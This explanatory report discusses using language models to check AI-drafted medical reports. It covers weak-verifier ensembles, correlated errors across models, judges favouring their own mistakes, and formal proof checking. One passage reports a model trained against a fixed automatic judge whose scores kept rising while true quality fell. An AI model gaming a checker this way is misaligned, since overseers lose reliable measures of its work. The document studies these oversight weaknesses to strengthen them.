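Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both writers and checkers on maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. Like Song and colleagues, they found that checkers caught fewer of the mistakes that strong writers made. GPT-4o, though a stronger model, was sometimes no more useful as a checker than a small open model when the writer was strong or the questions were very easy or very hard.

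Upgrading the drafting model may therefore make a company's checker less sensitive, even though nobody has changed the checker. The finished report can still improve. Suppose the old model left 200 unsupported statements in a report and the checker caught 90% of them, leaving 20. If the new model leaves only 40, the report will be no worse than the old one as long as the checker catches at least half of them. The company would have to measure the checker's sensitivity again, though, because the old 90% figure no longer applies.

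### Combining weak checkers

Several checkers together may be good enough even if no single one is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which combines 33 open models as checkers. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and the checkers scored every answer. Weaver then estimated each checker's reliability, mainly from how the checkers' verdicts agreed, and gave the better ones more weight. It had to be given the correct answers to only about 1% of the questions.

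The first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and choosing the most common answer raised this to 72.2%. Weaver reached 87.7%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of questions, so a perfect checker would have gained only another 4.2 points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this shortfall the generation-verification gap, so a small gap means that the checkers work well. *Mind the Gap* uses a different formula, in which a gap of zero means that checking adds nothing.

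The questions came from maths, science and general-knowledge tests with clear right answers. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on a claim such as "no meaningful difference in serious adverse events". A company also has only one draft to check, so it can't pick the best of 100 answers.

### Which costs are falling

Running Weaver's 33 checkers takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one small model to imitate their combined verdict. It kept at least 98% of the accuracy. The paper reports a computing saving of up to 99.97%, though its figures for one test, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, imply about 97%. Either saving is some evidence that the computing needed for a check by a language model can fall very quickly.

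Davidson and colleagues found that the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones. Small checkers may therefore appear accurate on a mostly correct draft while missing its errors.

The cost of human checking falls much more slowly than the cost of writing. Chip designers have a similar problem. According to *GenAI for Systems* (2026), models can produce designs rapidly, but testing a design still takes many simulations or slow formal checks. The paper proposes a series of checkers, in which fast, rough ones remove most failures and slow, precise ones examine the rest. Medical writing could be checked first by ordinary code, then by a language model, then by a person. The person's hours will then make up most of the cost, and those hours will fall only if the company can trust the earlier checks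 enough to let the person skip some statements.

### Errors that models share

Weaver's calculation assumes that the checkers make their mistakes independently. If ten checkers tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree, and the software will count their agreement as evidence of reliability. Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves found that adding more checkers helped less and less, partly because the checkers had similar biases on hard questions.

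In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this, because two good models will often agree on the right answer when the key is wrong. It could also be partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

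Shared mistakes distort a checker's verdicts. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones, and underrated stronger models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure overlap in mistakes with a formula that allows for chance:

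$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In the simplest version, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If they actually match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

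They found that all nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after they adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model above a larger, more accurate Llama model. In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, and the models are now old. More recently, Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on past stock market prices, but failed on the same items over twice as often as chance would predict.

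### Favouring one's own text

A model may also prefer its own writing, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to separate from ordinary error, because a model is usually also a poor judge of answers to questions it gets wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer than an equally wrong answer from a similar model.

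Recent evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several studies in which they did. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, found no strong pattern of this kind, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements also agreed least with people's.

The clearest medical evidence comes from questions about scans and other images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models judge wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. With this design, the analysis could account for lenient judges and for wrong answers that all the judges found convincing. All six models were still more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' mistakes. A judge that accepted half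 of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the answer from the judge didn't solve the problem. When a model answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible one 79% of the time. Turning the answer into a narrow question about one visible detail helped somewhat. This caught 24% of the wrong answers a model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. Larger models reading text may well do better, since these models accepted 71% of all wrong answers to begin with.

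### Forty unsupported statements, again

The earlier estimates for the invented report assumed a checker that catches 90% of unsupported statements. If its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, it misses 4 of the 40. If the writer and the checker tend to make the same mistakes, such as reading "no significant difference" as "no difference", the checker might miss 60% of this writer's errors and leave 24. The vendor could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 90% in both cases, because it may have tested the checker on errors from many other writers.

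A drop this large is a pessimistic guess. If the odds ratios from the image questions applied here, a checker that misses 10% of other writers' errors would miss about 20% to 49% of its own, which would leave 8 to 19 erroneous statements undetected.

A second checker has the same problem. If two checkers each miss 10% of the errors independently, both will miss only 1%, so on average less than one of the 40 errors gets through. If they miss the same errors, 4 get through, however many similar checkers the company adds.

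### Measuring the overlap

A company can find out which case it is in by testing the checker on its own writer's mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models in this way, using data whose correct answers are known. The company would proceed as follows:

1. People check drafts against their sources and collect 100 unsupported statements that the drafting model really wrote. They must not use the checker to find them, since it would then appear to have missed nothing.
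2. They collect another 100 from other models and from human writers, with a similar mix of wrong numbers, overstated claims and other faults.
3. The checker judges all 200, mixed with supported statements and with no indication of who wrote what.
4. A checker built on an unrelated model judges the same set.

Suppose the first checker misses 60 of the drafting model's 100 errors and 10 of the others. If the unrelated checker misses about 55 of the drafting model's errors, those errors are hard to spot, and changing the checker won't help much. If the unrelated checker misses only 10, the first checker tends to miss the same errors as the drafting model, and the company should replace it. A hundred errors is enough to tell these results apart, because the 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 69% for 60 misses and about 6% to 17% for 10.

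Finding the errors takes the most time. At 40 errors per 2,000 statements, people would have to check at least 5,000 statements to find 100 errors, which takes about 208 hours at two and a half minutes each. Planting errors takes far less time, but people tend to plant the kinds of mistake they already know about, and it matters more to learn which mistakes this particular model makes.

Until a company has done such a test, it makes sense to choose a checker from a different developer. Lu and colleagues found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the writer's. But accurate models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so choosing a different developer doesn't guarantee that the checker will catch the writer's errors.

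### What a proof checker can do

In mathematics, checking has kept pace with writing even for a very long proof. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026, and that he had found it with Anthropic's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, without a break, would take a person more than five years. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with computer checks, which he describes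 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Lean can do this because a small program applies fixed rules of logic to each step. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how convincing a mistake looks. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but that statement is much shorter than the proof.

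*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for such a checker. Its verdicts must match the truth, checking an answer must take far less work than producing it, and the checker must stay reliable when a writer learns to satisfy it. The paper argues that only formal fields, such as proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules, have checkers that meet all three.

The last condition matters for drafting software that rewrites a flagged sentence until the checker passes it. Rewriting removes the errors the checker detects and leaves the rest. The paper cites an experiment in which a model was trained to score well with a fixed automatic judge. Its scores kept rising, while the true quality of its answers rose and then fell. A company that uses one checker to steer its drafting model should therefore measure errors with another that isn't used in drafting.

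A program like Lean can't check all of a medical report, because medical prose has no complete formal specification. Nobody has defined "well tolerated" in a way that settles every case, and no list covers everything an assessor might need to know about a new drug. A report also depends on facts outside any formal system. Lean starts from axioms that mathematicians have agreed to accept, whereas the count of 12 starts from hospital records. If those records were incomplete, the count would be wrong even if every logical step were correct.

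### How close medical claims come

Some claims in a report come close to the mathematical case, and others are nowhere near it. The table starts with the closest.

| Claim | What would settle it | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 is 5.0% of 240 | Arithmetic and a rounding rule | Ordinary code |
| The table gives 12 of 240 for the drug group | The cell named in the ledger | Ordinary code |
| Twelve patients in the dataset meet the trial's definition | The dataset and an exact counting rule | Independently written code, plus a person who checks the rule |
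| A published paper reports the same result | The paper's text and tables | Language model, with a person for doubtful cases |
| There was no meaningful difference between the groups | A decision about how large a difference matters | Physician and statistician |
| The drug was well tolerated | A judgement about all the safety results | Physician |
| The summary leaves out nothing important | No complete list exists | Physician, with code that searches the tables for candidates |

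Checking already keeps pace with writing for claims that code can verify, because a computer can test thousands of them in seconds and is unlikely to repeat the writer's mistakes. Shared errors are mainly a risk for claims in the middle of the table, where one language model evaluates another's interpretation of a source. A clinical study report contains many claims of the kinds listed first in the table, so more of its checking can be automated than in a Clinical Overview.

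None of these checks would find the thirteenth patient, whose event appears only in the hospital's records.

A company can move some claims up the table by defining them in advance. For instance, the trial plan could state that rates of serious adverse events count as similar if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference is below a fixed margin. A program could then check the word "similar" as easily as it checks a percentage. In the invented trial, the upper end is 4.9 percentage points, so the program would reject the claim at a margin of three points and accept it at five. But a physician still has to choose the margin, and five points would be generous, since a rise of 4.9 points would more than double the placebo rate of 3.8%.
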